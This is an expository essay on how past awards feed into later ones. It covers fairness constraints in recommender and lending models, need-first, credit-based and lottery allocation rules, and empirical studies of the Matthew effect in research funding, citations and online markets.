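Social networks suggest new contacts to their members, and the people suggested tend to gain connections. Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, simulated a network of 1,000 members, 65 per cent in a majority group and 35 per cent in a minority. From time to time, each member sees a list of 20 suggested contacts. Members are more likely to connect with people who have similar characteristics or share many of their contacts, and members with large networks connect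 more readily in general.

The researchers tested two constraints on the lists over 2,500 time steps. Parity of exposure gives the average member of each group equal visibility, with places near the top of a list counting for more. Parity of utility also accounts for how likely the viewer is to connect, so the average member of each group can expect the same number of new connections from the list. Neither constraint stopped the difference in average network size between the groups from growing. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that such measures can create an illusion of fairness.

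Exposure parity fails to equalise connections because the same visibility is worth more to someone who has many contacts in common with the viewers. Utility parity corrects for that, but only for the people on the lists. It still fails, probably because viewers gain connections too, and well-connected members see lists more often. A rule that applies to each list can't remove the advantage of seeing more lists. In the simulation, a member with 100 contacts gets a new list every 333 steps on average, and a member with 50 contacts gets one every 500.

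### Aiming at the condition itself

If equal rates don't reliably improve a group's condition, a decision-maker could aim at the condition directly. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* proposes that the lender decide how much profit it can afford to lose, then lend to B in whatever way raises B's average score most. In the five-band example, this means lending to 40 per cent of B. The lender's total profit falls by just over 1 per cent, from 370 to 365, and B's average score rises by 14.25 points. Demographic parity costs the lender 20 per cent of its profit and lowers B's scores.

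This policy helps B, but the gap still grows. A's average score rises by 42 points in the same round, because most of its members get loans they are likely to repay. To keep the gap from growing, the lender would have to cut A's loans from 720 to about 244 and lose about two thirds of its profit.

Shahin Jabbari and Chen Wang prove in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* that the loss can be even larger. They require the groups' average scores to end up within a set distance of each other, and they study the worst-case price of fairness. For a single round, this price approaches 100 per cent as the permitted distance approaches zero, even when the two groups start out almost identical.

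If the gap between two groups may not grow, a lender can lose all its profit even when the groups are 99 per cent alike. In an extreme case, two groups of 1,000 people match one for one, except that ten people in A are excellent borrowers and their ten counterparts in B are hopeless ones. The lender can profit only from the ten in A, but each loan to them raises A's average and widens the gap. The lender therefore can't make those loans and earns nothing.

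#### Investment over many rounds

Over many rounds, the lender can close the gap by raising B instead of holding A back. Borrowers with a repayment chance between 67 and 80 per cent lose the lender money at first, but their scores tend to rise, and they may become profitable later. Suppose lending to someone who starts at 75 per cent raises their chance of repaying by two percentage points a year. The lender loses 0.25 in the first year, so a lender who looked only one year ahead would not make the loan. It loses another 0.15 in the second year and 0.05 in the third, then gains 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 over the next three, so it breaks even after six years and profits from then on.

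Jabbari and Wang prove results for two simple policies of this kind. The first lends to people in either group who succeeded in the previous round and whose scores are expected to rise. After enough rounds, the price of fairness under this policy is at most roughly proportional to the chance that a worthwhile borrower fails. The second lends to everyone whose score is expected to rise, but updates scores only after several loans, so that luck averages out. Under this policy, the price falls to zero. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, an investment policy reduced the gap and produced more total profit than three alternatives, including maximising each year's profit and forcing the expected gap to zero in every round.

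The proofs rest on strong assumptions. For the first policy, Jabbari and Wang assume that people who are worth lending to almost never fail, but a borrower with a 67 to 80 per cent chance of repaying fails at least a fifth of the time. The guaranteed reduction in the gap is also modest, at about half of A's lead among people worth lending to. The simulation is somewhat reassuring, because it breaks one of the assumptions behind the first policy and the price still stays low.

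A more serious limitation is that neither policy lends to people whose scores would be expected to fall if they took a loan. If B has more of these people, part of the gap remains, and the loss from limiting the gap stays small only if the limit is loose enough to allow for this. A government that wanted to help them would have to offer something other than loans.

The model also doesn't limit the number of loans, so investing in B takes nothing from A. A research council with 100 grants has to take from A whatever it invests in B, and it can't wait for everyone to reach the top and then fund them all. Jabbari and Wang leave the problem of limited resources, such as places in college admissions, for future work.

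### When the lender gains as well

A lender would have its own reason to lend more fairly if doing so left it better off. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, work out when this happens. They start with a borrower on whom the lender breaks even on average, which in the example above means someone with an 80 per cent chance of repaying. Suppose repaying raises this person's chance of repaying the next loan to 85 per cent. The lender can then expect to earn 5 × 0.85 − 4 = 0.25 on that loan. If the borrower defaults, the lender refuses the next application and loses nothing further. Since 80 per cent of such borrowers repay, the first loan is worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 to the lender in the following round.

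The same is true of people just below the break-even point, because the expected loss on their first loan is tiny. A fairness requirement that makes the lender accept a few more such people from the disadvantaged group can therefore raise the lender's later profit.

Whether the lender gains overall depends on how the policy measures fairness. A Rawlsian measure uses only the refusal rate of the worse-off group, so the lender can improve it by accepting more people from that group without changing its decisions for the other group. An egalitarian measure uses the difference between the two refusal rates, which the lender can also reduce by refusing more people from the better-off group, but it then loses good customers.

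Valdrighi and colleagues tested both measures on American credit scores, using a weight between 0 and 1 to set how much fairness counts against the lender's own results. A default lowered a score by 150 points and a refusal lowered it by 50. Under the Rawlsian measure, whenever the weight was very small, some fairer policy would have been better for the lender or the worse-off group without being worse for the other. The table gives the smallest weight that avoided this for each of three rewards for repayment.

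| Points gained by repaying | Smallest sensible weight on fairness | Cutoff for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | about 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | about 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | about 0.27 | about 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the cutoff for Black applicants was about 655. The cutoff for white applicants did not change in any of the three cases. Under the egalitarian measure, with 75 points for repayment, the lender also raised the cutoff for white applicants, from about 600 to as much as 700. Because white applicants were 88 per cent of the population, the lost business outweighed the gains. The lender therefore did best by ignoring fairness.

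These results cover one round ahead and include the lender's profit only after the scores have changed. They omit the lender's loss on the extra loans in the first round, which is small when the cutoff is just below the break-even point but grows as the cutoff falls further.

#### Why the borrower may not gain

The lender gains from the borrowers who repay, while the harm of a lower score falls on those who default. If repayment added only 20 points and default still subtracted 150, a borrower with an 80 per cent chance of repaying would lose 14 points on average (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 150 = −14). The lender would still gain, as long as the 20 points made the next repayment any more likely.

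A lender who aims for accuracy can even benefit from defaults. If 100 applicants each have a 45 per cent chance of repaying, and both defaults and refusals of people who would have repaid count as mistakes, a lender who refuses everyone makes 45 mistakes a year. If it lends to all of them once, 55 default. If default cuts their chance of repaying to 20 per cent, refusing those 55 the following year is a mistake in only 11 cases. Lending again to the 45 who repaid, whose chances are unchanged, leads to about 25 defaults. The lender then makes about 36 mistakes that year instead of 45, because default has made more than half of the applicants worse risks.

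Valdrighi and colleagues found this effect in a simulation where scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the lender put more weight on fairness, its accuracy improved, but Black applicants' average chance of repaying fell. The extra loans did not increase the lender's profits. To tell whether a policy is helping a group, a regulator therefore has to measure the group's own condition, since the lender's accuracy can improve while that condition gets worse.

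### Knowing enough to steer

The main objection to steering is that it requires someone to know what an award will do to the people who get it, whereas demographic parity requires no such estimate. Suppose a default lowers a borrower's score by 300 points instead of 150. A loan then helps only people whose chance of repaying is above 80 per cent. A lender who still believed the figure was 150 would expand its lending from 20 to 40 per cent of B, expecting to increase B's gain by about a third. The gain would instead fall by half, from 7.5 points to 3.75.

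Liu, Dean and colleagues accept that their proposal works only as well as its model of outcomes. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) aims to reduce this dependence with a method that needs no formula linking a decision to its later effects. The method works with any later outcome that someone can observe and measure, such as a borrower's savings rate, but it doesn't solve the problem of people whose outcomes nobody observes.

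Feedback can replace some of the missing knowledge. Raab and Liu's controller needs only the size of each group and its current qualified share. But the designer of such a controller must still know which direction of adjustment narrows the gap. In their model, lowering the cutoff for the weaker group, which most people would try first, reduces the incentive to qualify and widens the gap.

Most of these remedies set different cutoffs for different groups, and Valdrighi and colleagues note that the law may restrict this in lending. A bank that can't use group membership can't run Raab and Liu's controller.

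*Achievement and Fragility of Long-term Equitability* (Simonetto and Notarnicola, 2022) studies a government agency that divides a yearly budget among communities. Part of each community's welfare carries over from one year to the next, and the subsidy adds to it. If 80 per cent carries over and each unit of money adds one unit of welfare, a steady subsidy of 20 a year eventually brings welfare to 100. The agency needs only an estimate of the welfare level that steady funding eventually produces, not a model of how welfare changes from year to year. Each community can work out this estimate from its own records. The agency corrects the allocation every year in response to the communities' results and feedback.

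Equal outcomes usually require unequal funding, which makes them politically fragile. Suppose money does half as much good in community B as in A, perhaps because B has worse roads and fewer trained staff. With a budget of 30, the agency can bring both to a welfare level of 50 by giving A 10 and B 20. Equal funding of 15 each would leave A at 75 and B at 37.5. A compromise halfway between the two, with 12.5 for A and 17.5 for B, leads to 62.5 and 43.75. This small move toward equal funding raises total welfare by only 6 per cent and opens a gap of almost 19 points.

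Simonetto and Notarnicola report a similar pattern in examples based on health and education subsidies in sub-Saharan Africa. The agency easily lost equality of outcomes once it also gave weight to equal allocation, and a naive compromise did not significantly benefit the communities. Their results suggest that subsidies alone are not enough to produce equality, and they argue for investing in systemic change too. In the example, that would mean building B's roads and training its staff so that B no longer needed twice as much money to reach the same level.

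## The view that allocation should follow need, credit or chance

A council could avoid much of the estimation that steering requires by no longer treating a past grant as a reason to award another. It could ignore past grants and help whoever is worst off, treat a grant as a debt so that winners wait while others catch up, or draw lots among everyone who meets a basic standard.

### Need

Wu and colleagues extended Radner and Rothschild's comparison between putting out fires and staying with a winner to a world that already favours winners. Each of N people has a level of welfare U, and in every round a planner can help M of them. The expected change in a person's welfare is

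$$\begin{cases} f(U) & \text{with help,}\\ -g(U) & \text{without help.}\end{cases}$$

A person who gets help gains f, which is larger for people with higher welfare, and a person who goes without loses g, which is larger for people with lower welfare. Getting help also avoids the loss, so the immediate benefit of helping someone is f + g. The need-first rule helps the M people with the lowest welfare. The utilitarian rule helps the M people with the largest f + g, who are the best off if f + g rises with welfare.

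Suppose there are four households and one grant a year. A comfortable household, with more than 100 points, gains 12 points in a year with the grant and loses 1 in a year without it. A poor household, with fewer than 100, gains 8 with the grant and loses 2 without it. The grant's immediate benefit is therefore 13 points for a comfortable household and 10 for a poor one. One household starts at 150 and the other three at 50.

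The utilitarian planner gives the grant to the comfortable household every year. That household gains 12 points, the other three lose 2 each, and total welfare rises by 6 a year. The need-first planner rotates the grant among the three poor households. Each year the recipient gains 8, the other two poor households lose 2 each, and the comfortable household loses 1, so total welfare rises by 3. But the poor households together gain about 4 points a year, and after about 38 years all three have passed 100. After that, whichever household receives the grant gains 12 and the other three lose 1 each, so the total rises by 9 a year. The need-first total overtakes the utilitarian total about 75 years from the start.

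So preventing decline can beat backing winners because the need-first planner eventually has four comfortable households to choose from. In the long run each grant does as much good under one rule as under the other, and the difference lies in how much the people without grants lose. Wu and colleagues prove this for the general case. Write f⁺ and f⁻ for the largest and smallest gains, and g⁺ and g⁻ for the largest and smallest losses. The long-run growth in average welfare is then

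$$R_{\text{need-first}}=\frac{M}{N}f^{+}-\frac{N-M}{N}g^{-},\qquad R_{\text{utilitarian}}=\frac{M}{N}f^{+}-\frac{N-M}{N}g^{+}.$$

The first formula holds only if the budget is large enough, which Wu and colleagues call the survival condition. When everyone has the same limits on gains and losses, it comes down to

$$M f^{-} > (N-M)\,g^{+}.$$

The condition is that total welfare rises even if everyone gains as little and loses as much as possible. It holds in the example because 8 is more than 3 × 2 = 6.

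The ruin condition is the opposite case, in which M f⁺ < (N − M) g⁻ and the budget is too small even at best. Suppose a comfortable household without the grant loses 5 points a year and a poor one loses 6. Three comfortable households then lose 15 points in total while the fourth gains 12. The need-first planner spreads the help around, but all four households fall into poverty and their average welfare drops by 2.5 points a year. The utilitarian planner keeps one household's welfare growing, and the average drops by 1.5. The theorems don't cover cases where neither condition holds.

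#### Is the help wasted?

Critics of need-first allocation say it wastes resources on people who gain least from them. In the example, they are right about the total for the first 75 years, which is longer than most planners can wait. Wu and colleagues found a similar delay in a simulation that took its starting incomes from a long-running survey of American households. They treated every 200 respondents with similar incomes as one person, giving 206 people, and helped either one or ten of them per round. The utilitarian rules led at first, but the need-first rules overtook them after a few hundred rounds, or decades if a round is a month. The researchers generated the gains and losses themselves rather than taking them from the survey, so the simulation doesn't show that American households behave this way.

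The long-run result also requires that neglected people keep losing welfare without limit. If the three neglected households in the first example stopped losing welfare at zero, the utilitarian rule would do better.

| Average change per household per year | Need-first | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| First year | +0.75 | +1.5 |
| Long run, survival condition holds | +2.25 | +1.5 |
| Long run, ruin condition holds | −2.5 | −1.5 |
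| Long run, as in the second row, but losses stop at zero | +2.25 | +3 |

Wu and colleagues' other simulations fit this pattern. The need-first rules had the advantage when poorer people lost more, the rules tied when everyone lost the same amount, and the utilitarian rules did better when richer people lost more. Debts and untreated illness can get worse for a very long time, but a household's income can't fall below zero, so the answer may depend on what the planner counts as welfare. (A supporter of the need-first rule could also object to the whole comparison, since in the last row the utilitarian average hides three households with nothing.)

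Large differences between people also weaken the case for need-first allocation. When Wu and colleagues let the limits on gains and losses vary from person to person, the need-first rule kept its long-run lead only if the variation was not too large.

Some governments have moved away from allocating by need. Wu and colleagues cite Austria, which in 2020 introduced an algorithm to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work and gave most support to people with intermediate chances. This makes sense if support helps that group most and the budget can't save everyone. They suggest estimating gains and losses with small pilot experiments before choosing a rule. A planner would need only rough figures to check the survival condition.

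### Credit

To allocate by credit, a planner only has to record who received what, whereas allocating by need requires measuring welfare. Under a credit rule, a past award lowers the next one. Suppose the research council decides that each group is entitled to 50 grants a year, and this year A gets 55 and B gets 45. A then owes five grants, so next year the council gives A 45 and B 55. That settles the debt, and both groups get 50 a year from then on unless something disturbs the split again.

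The best-developed version of this idea comes from shared computing. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, study users who each contribute machines to a common pool and need different numbers of machines at different times. A common rule maximises the minimum allocation in each round, without considering earlier rounds. It raises the allocation of whoever has least until that user has enough or the machines run out.

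For example, two laboratories, A and B, might contribute 10 machines each. A wants 20 machines every week for four weeks. B wants none for the first two weeks and 40 in each of the next two, so each laboratory wants 80 machine-weeks in total.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, maximising the minimum each week | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| B, maximising the minimum each week | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
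| A, with credit | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| B, with credit | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

In the first two rows, each week's split looks fair on its own, but A ends up with three times as much as B. B lent A its machines for two weeks and got nothing back. Zahedi and Freeman note that the gap can grow in proportion to the number of users, even if their average demand is equal.

Equalising running totals is one possible fix, but it can punish people for using their own property. Suppose A uses only its own ten machines for two weeks while B uses none, and then both want 20. To equalise the totals, the pool would give B all 20 machines in the third week. A would then have had 20 machine-weeks over the three weeks, but it would have had 30 if it had never joined the pool.

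*Credit fairness* avoids this by counting only what users lend and borrow. Everyone starts with a balance of zero. A user who takes less than they contributed can't lose credit, and must gain at least one unit for each of their machines that others use. A user who takes more than they contributed can't gain credit, and total credit can never grow. Each user's fair share in a round is their contribution plus their balance, which may be negative. No user may get more than their fair share while another who wants more gets less than theirs, and a user who isn't in debt can always have their own machines back.

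Zahedi and Freeman's mechanism, LendRecoup, first meets everyone's demand up to that fair share. If machines are left over, it favours users whose running totals are low compared with what they contributed. It then adds one credit for each machine lent and subtracts one for each machine borrowed. In the four-week example, B starts week 3 with 20 credits and spends ten in each of the last two weeks.

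The researchers simulated 50 users over 500 rounds, with demands based on 2011 records from a Google computing cluster. All the rules they compared put the same number of machines to use, so the rules differed only in who got the machines.

| Rule | Users worse off than on their own | Worst-served user's total as a share of the best-served user's, relative to contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the minimum each round | 0% | 8% |
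| Equalise running totals | 36% | 40% |
| LendRecoup | 0% | 26% |

LendRecoup leaves more inequality than equalising running totals does, but nobody in the simulation lost by taking part. If people can leave the pool, that guarantee probably matters more than equal totals.

#### Can people game it?

If going without earns credit, people may pretend to need less than they do. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no mechanism can make honest reporting every user's best strategy while also being credit fair, leaving no machine idle when someone wants it, and treating users alike regardless of their names. In their proof, three users contribute one machine each, and the first user can gain by claiming to need nothing in round 1.

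| First user | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Gets if honest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Gets after the lie | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

The lie helps the liar only because a large need arises in round 5. If the pool had closed after round 4, the liar would have had 1.5 machines instead of 2. Under LendRecoup, lying never increases what a user gets in the current round, so a user who lies is betting on future demand, though a laboratory that knows its own schedule could do so quite safely.

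Another way to discourage exaggeration is to make people spend a limited currency to get priority. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) tested a currency called karma, which people spend to go first, earn by giving way and cannot buy with money. The researchers recruited 400 people online and put them in groups of 20 for 50 rounds. Everyone started with nine units of karma. In each round the computer paired people at random and privately told each person how urgent their need was. Both then made a sealed bid. The higher bidder won points equal to their urgency and gave up the karma they had bid, which the computer shared out among the group.

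Low urgency was worth 1 point. High urgency was worth 5 points for half of the participants, who faced it half the time, and 9 points for the others, who faced it a quarter of the time. If the more urgent person always won, total scores would be 33 per cent above random allocation in the first case and 50 per cent above it in the second. The median group gained 5 per cent in the first case and 9 per cent in the second, and 19 of the 20 groups did better than random allocation. Participants often bid too much when their urgency was low, which left them short of karma later.

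The gains were also widely spread. Elokda and colleagues ranked participants by how much they gained and compared each tenth with the corresponding tenth under random allocation. Every tenth did better with karma except the lowest, which did worse largely because it contained most of the 23 people who stopped playing, for whom the computer bid zero. Eighty per cent did better with karma than with taking turns.

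Karma limits exaggeration better than asking people how urgent their need is, since anyone asked would claim the highest urgency. But it rewards people who pay attention and plan ahead, so a new gap could open between equally needy groups if one has less time to manage its bids. Elokda and colleagues cite a working example in American food banks, which bid "shares" for donated food in a system that redistributes the shares every day. Food banks have staff who can learn to bid, but an overworked applicant for a small grant may be unable to.

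Credit fairness and karma both depend on an agreed starting point. Users in Zahedi and Freeman's work have a claim because they lent something they owned, and participants in Elokda and colleagues' work all started with equal karma. A laboratory that loses a grant competition has lent nothing, so the council must first decide what each group is entitled to. Even if it entitles every group to the same amount, the condition gap may remain.

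### Chance

A lottery ignores both past record and need. In the four-household example, it gives each household the grant a quarter of the time, and average welfare grows by 2.25 points a year in the long run, the same as under the need-first rule. Wu and colleagues prove that the two rules have equal long-run growth whenever the survival condition holds, because random help also keeps anyone from declining for ever. In their simulation, the lottery took longer to reach the long-run rate, but the delay was shorter when the planner could help ten people per round.

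Research funders rarely hold a draw that open. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began using a lottery for its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000 in 2022. According to its *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023), experts still check that each application passes a quality threshold, much as in ordinary peer review. About 60 per cent of applications pass, and the lottery picks the winners from these. In autumn 2024 the Academy extended the trial to seed funding for early-career researchers.

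#### Who applies and who wins

Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported that, after four rounds, the non-white share of applicants had risen from 25 to 35 per cent and the non-white share of winners from 19 to 34 per cent. Those figures imply that a non-white applicant's chance of winning rose from about 70 to about 96 per cent of other applicants' chance. The change in the mix of applicants alone would have raised the non-white share of winners to about 27 per cent, and the change in relative chances alone would have raised it to about 24 per cent.

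Announcing a lottery may itself have encouraged people to apply who expected reviewers to be biased against them. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes over the same years could have contributed. After the first two rounds, the academy cautioned that chance might explain the early trends, Times Higher Education reported in *More minority academics win funding in UK random grant trial*.

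The number of applicants rose by about 70 per cent, according to the British Academy. If the number of grants stays the same, a rise of that size cuts the average applicant's chance of success by about 40 per cent. More applications also mean more work for the experts who check them, though one aim of the trial was to reduce their workload. However, the academy's chief executive told Times Higher Education that rejected applicants were more accepting of the outcome.

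The Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, a German funder, introduced a lottery before peer review, which applicants entered by submitting an outline of at most 1,500 characters. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) describes a study that compared the foundation's awards before and after the change. Women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter, and the researchers say the approach can also cut costs and make applying less work.

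New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery to choose among short-listed applicants since 2013. Because chance decides which of them win, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues could treat the lottery as an experiment on how a grant affects a researcher's output (*The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*).

#### The urn with a lottery

A council that holds a lottery empties the urn each year and puts in one ball for every eligible applicant, whereas the Pólya urn adds balls for past winners. Suppose two groups each have 120 eligible laboratories and the council draws 100 in total. In about a third of years, one group will get at least 54 grants. If the same number are eligible the next year, the groups have even chances again, and over ten years the luck mostly averages out.

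But last year's grants may affect who is eligible. Suppose a laboratory that held a grant last year has a 90 per cent chance of passing the threshold, because it has more to show, while one without a grant has a 50 per cent chance. If A held 55 grants and B held 45, then 0.9 × 55 + 0.5 × 145 = 122 of A's laboratories pass and 118 of B's do. A can expect 50.8 per cent of the next grants. The lottery has cut A's lead over an even split from five percentage points to less than one, equivalent to a γ of about 0.17 in the share model. The remaining feedback is far too weak to keep a gap open by itself.

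A lottery among eligible applicants is fair to everyone in it, but it passes on any lasting inequality in who is eligible. If A's better equipment means that 150 of its laboratories pass the threshold every year and only 90 of B's do, A will get an average of 62.5 of the 100 grants each year. A threshold can also exclude the people whom a lottery would keep from declining. If one of the four households could never enter the draw, the other three would do better than before, but the excluded one would lose 2 points every year.

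#### Does it disregard merit?

Many researchers dislike the idea that a funder might pass over an excellent project for one that is merely good enough. Roumbanis (2019), in *Blind luck*, replies that reviewers already decide much funding on small differences in quality, because so many people compete for so little money. Joseph and colleagues' merit-based definition of fairness would also call for a lottery between projects that reviewers can't tell apart.

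A lottery lowers the average quality of funded projects more when reviewers can accurately rank the applications that pass. Suppose 240 pass, the council can fund 100, and both review scores and true quality follow bell curves. If the correlation between scores and quality is 0.2, funding the top 100 instead of drawing lots raises the average quality of funded projects by about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the correlation is 0.7, the gain is about two thirds of a standard deviation, and a lottery becomes hard to defend on Roumbanis's grounds.

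The council could protect quality with a stricter threshold, but that would bring back some of the feedback. Suppose 70 per cent of last year's grant-holders now pass, but only 20 per cent of other laboratories do. Then 130 laboratories are eligible for 100 grants, so chance matters much less. A's lead of five percentage points shrinks to 1.9 after one round, compared with 0.8 under the easier threshold.

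## How strongly past awards feed into later ones: the experiments

The size of γ depends on whether winning a grant makes a laboratory more likely to win the next one, and whether each further grant raises its chances by more or less than the last. We can't learn either from a list of past winners, because good laboratories win repeatedly anyway. Suppose half of all applicants win 40 per cent of the time, the other half win 10 per cent, and a grant has no effect on later success. Past winners will still win their next competition 34 per cent of the time, and past losers only 22 per cent.

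A lottery would solve this problem, but few funders hold one. Many rank applications by score and fund those above a cutoff. Scores are imprecise, so applicants just above the cutoff should be about as good as those just below it, and luck largely decides who falls on which side. If their later careers differ sharply, the grant is the likely cause. Statisticians call this a *regression discontinuity* design. Its main weakness is that it measures the effect of a grant only for applicants near the cutoff, and the effect may be larger or smaller for top applicants.

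### Grants just above and just below the line

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) used this design to study a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhD graduates. It compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers. Of the narrow winners, 26 per cent later won a mid-career grant from the same programme, compared with 10 per cent of the narrow losers. No other pair of neighbouring ranks differed significantly, so the jump at the funding cutoff is hard to attribute to talent.

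The funding gap between narrow winners and narrow losers kept growing. The winners had received about €40,000 more from four major Dutch and European grants four years after the competition, and about €180,000 more after eight years, not counting the original €250,000. Ten to 16 years later, 28 per cent of the winners were full professors, compared with 19 per cent of the losers.

Better research doesn't seem to explain this. After the competition, applicants just above the funding line did not have more publications or citations than those just below it, or a higher h-index, which combines the two. The earlier grant itself may have impressed reviewers, or it may have given its holders time to write better proposals.

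Part of the gap arose because losers stopped applying. Only 40 per cent of them entered the mid-career competition, compared with 59 per cent of the winners. The difference did not arise because losers left academia or moved abroad, but because they decided not to enter. Among those who did apply, 25 per cent of the losers and 44 per cent of the winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, with their own success rate of 25 per cent, about 15 per cent of them would have won instead of 10. That would have closed roughly 30 per cent of the gap. If they had kept their own application rate but succeeded as often as the winners, it would have closed nearly half. The rest comes from the two differences acting together. (The 30 per cent may be too high, since the people who gave up might have had weaker proposals than those who carried on.)

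Bol and colleagues suggest a cheap remedy, which is to tell narrow losers how close they came.

#### A much smaller effect at six other funders

Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on fourteen programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America, with more than 100,000 applications. Among all applicants, 26 per cent of those who won early funding won more later, compared with 15 per cent of those who didn't. Among applicants near the funding line, the figures were 20 and 18 per cent. The award itself therefore explains only about two or three of the 11 percentage points, and the rest reflects differences between the winners and the other applicants. Their analysis gives about a 9 per cent chance that the true effect near the line is zero or negative.

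The clearer finding is that past winners are more likely to apply again. In a statistical model of the whole data set, an average applicant had a 36 per cent chance of applying again within five years after winning funding, compared with 29 per cent after losing. Earlier funding did not raise review scores. *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, a summary by RoRI, the research institute that ran the study, likewise attributes the effect largely to repeat applications and not to favouritism by reviewers.

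It isn't clear why the Dutch effect was so much larger. The Dutch programme had an exact cut-off, while most of the six funders let panels depart from the scores, so Traag and colleagues' comparison of applicants near the line is less clean. They also tracked each applicant within only one funder, whereas the Dutch euro totals include European grants. The effect was weaker than average at Canada's health research agency, which offers bridge grants to highly ranked applicants who narrowly miss out.

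Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, didn't have complete scores. They studied 814 people who reached the last stage of British early-career competitions in medicine, weighting them so that winners and losers matched on age, earlier publications, earlier income and other recorded characteristics. This method can't correct for anything the funder didn't record, such as proposal quality. Winners had higher research income afterwards but didn't publish more. If the income figures include the award itself, it accounts for part of the income difference.

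The award raised citations for women but not for men. In interviews, women praised the protected time and mentoring that came with the award, and 14 of the 24 women had taken maternity leave while they held it. If a funder later rewards citations, equal awards would help women catch up, because the same award raises their citations more.

### Near misses who did better

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, found what looks like the opposite of a rich-get-richer effect. They compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 623 who narrowly missed one. The grants averaged 1.3 million dollars over five years. In those five years, 16.1 per cent of the near misses' papers were among the most cited 5 per cent in their field, compared with 13.3 per cent of the narrow winners' papers.

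The funding gap also closed. In the first five years, the near misses received $0.29 million less from the NIH. This was far less than the value of the grant they had missed, so they must have won a good deal of other NIH money. In the next five years, there was no significant difference.

However, these comparisons cover only people who stayed in the NIH system, and a near miss raised the chance of leaving it permanently by 12.6 percentage points. If the weaker near-miss applicants left, the remaining ones would look better even if nobody had improved. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing low-performing winners until both groups had lost the same fraction of people. The remaining near-miss applicants still did better, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the setback itself had probably made people better.

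The 2025 replication, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, casts doubt on that conclusion. If losers reapply only when their recent papers have done well, while winners reapply regardless, the losers who remain are unusually successful, and removing the weakest winners isn't enough to make the groups comparable. When Traag and colleagues counted everyone near the line, including people who never applied again, winners and losers had nearly identical citation rates after the first decision. In a report published with the paper, a referee adds that the advantage for losers seems to come from only one of the six funders.

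So there's little reason to think that losing makes people better scientists. The American study's remaining findings are that the money gap closed for those who stayed and that losers were more likely to leave.

### A prize and the papers written before it

A grant can help its holder through money or through prestige. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) isolates the effect of prestige by looking at papers that scientists published before they became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, one of the highest honours in American biomedicine. The appointment can't have improved those papers, so any extra citations must come from a change in how other scientists saw them or how much attention they paid to them.

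They paired 3,636 such papers with papers by scientists who had won only early-career prizes. Both papers in a pair appeared in the same journal in the same year and received citations at almost the same rate until the appointment.

The prestige effect was small and mostly confined to recent work. Papers from the year before the appointment gained about 24 citations over the next ten years, on top of the 68 that a comparable paper received, which moved them from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. Neither two-year-old papers nor older ones showed a gain as a group. MIT News' *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity* puts the average gain in the final version of the study, published in 2014, at 12 per cent.

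The gain was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and larger for scientists who were younger or less eminent when appointed. A well-known scientist with a paper in a famous journal gained little. This limits how far a leading scientist can pull ahead, because the same honour adds less to a record that is already strong.

Azoulay and colleagues also showed that the effect is easy to overstate. When they compared papers written after the appointment and matched only the scientists, the new investigators appeared to have a large advantage. That advantage shrank by more than a third when they also required the paired papers to come from the same journal.

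### Success handed out at random

*Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes field experiments that Arnout van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang and colleagues ran on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org. They gave an early success, such as a donation or a batch of signatures, to some projects or people and not to others, then watched what happened.

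Early success generally led to more success. A second set of trials varied the size of the gift and found that twice as much funding did not bring twice as much later success, and that help had much more effect on those who started with very little, according to *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), a release from University College London.

When the researchers added signatures to 200 petitions, this had no significant effect on later signing. In *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues tried again with 400 nearly identical petitions and varied the number of added signatures more widely. Later signing rose steadily with the number added, but the effect was small.

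People can also correct an unlucky start, even when they don't correct a lucky one. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, who randomly gave more than 100,000 comments on a website an up vote, a down vote or no vote. The comments given an up vote attracted more up votes. Those given a down vote attracted more down votes but even more up votes, and ended no worse than comments given no vote.

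#### Running history eight times

In the Pólya urn, comparing separate histories of awards can show whether the leader was better or just lucky early on, but a single history can't. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) produced such histories in *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*. Their 14,341 participants listened to unknown songs and could download the ones they liked. Some saw no information about other people's choices. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song.

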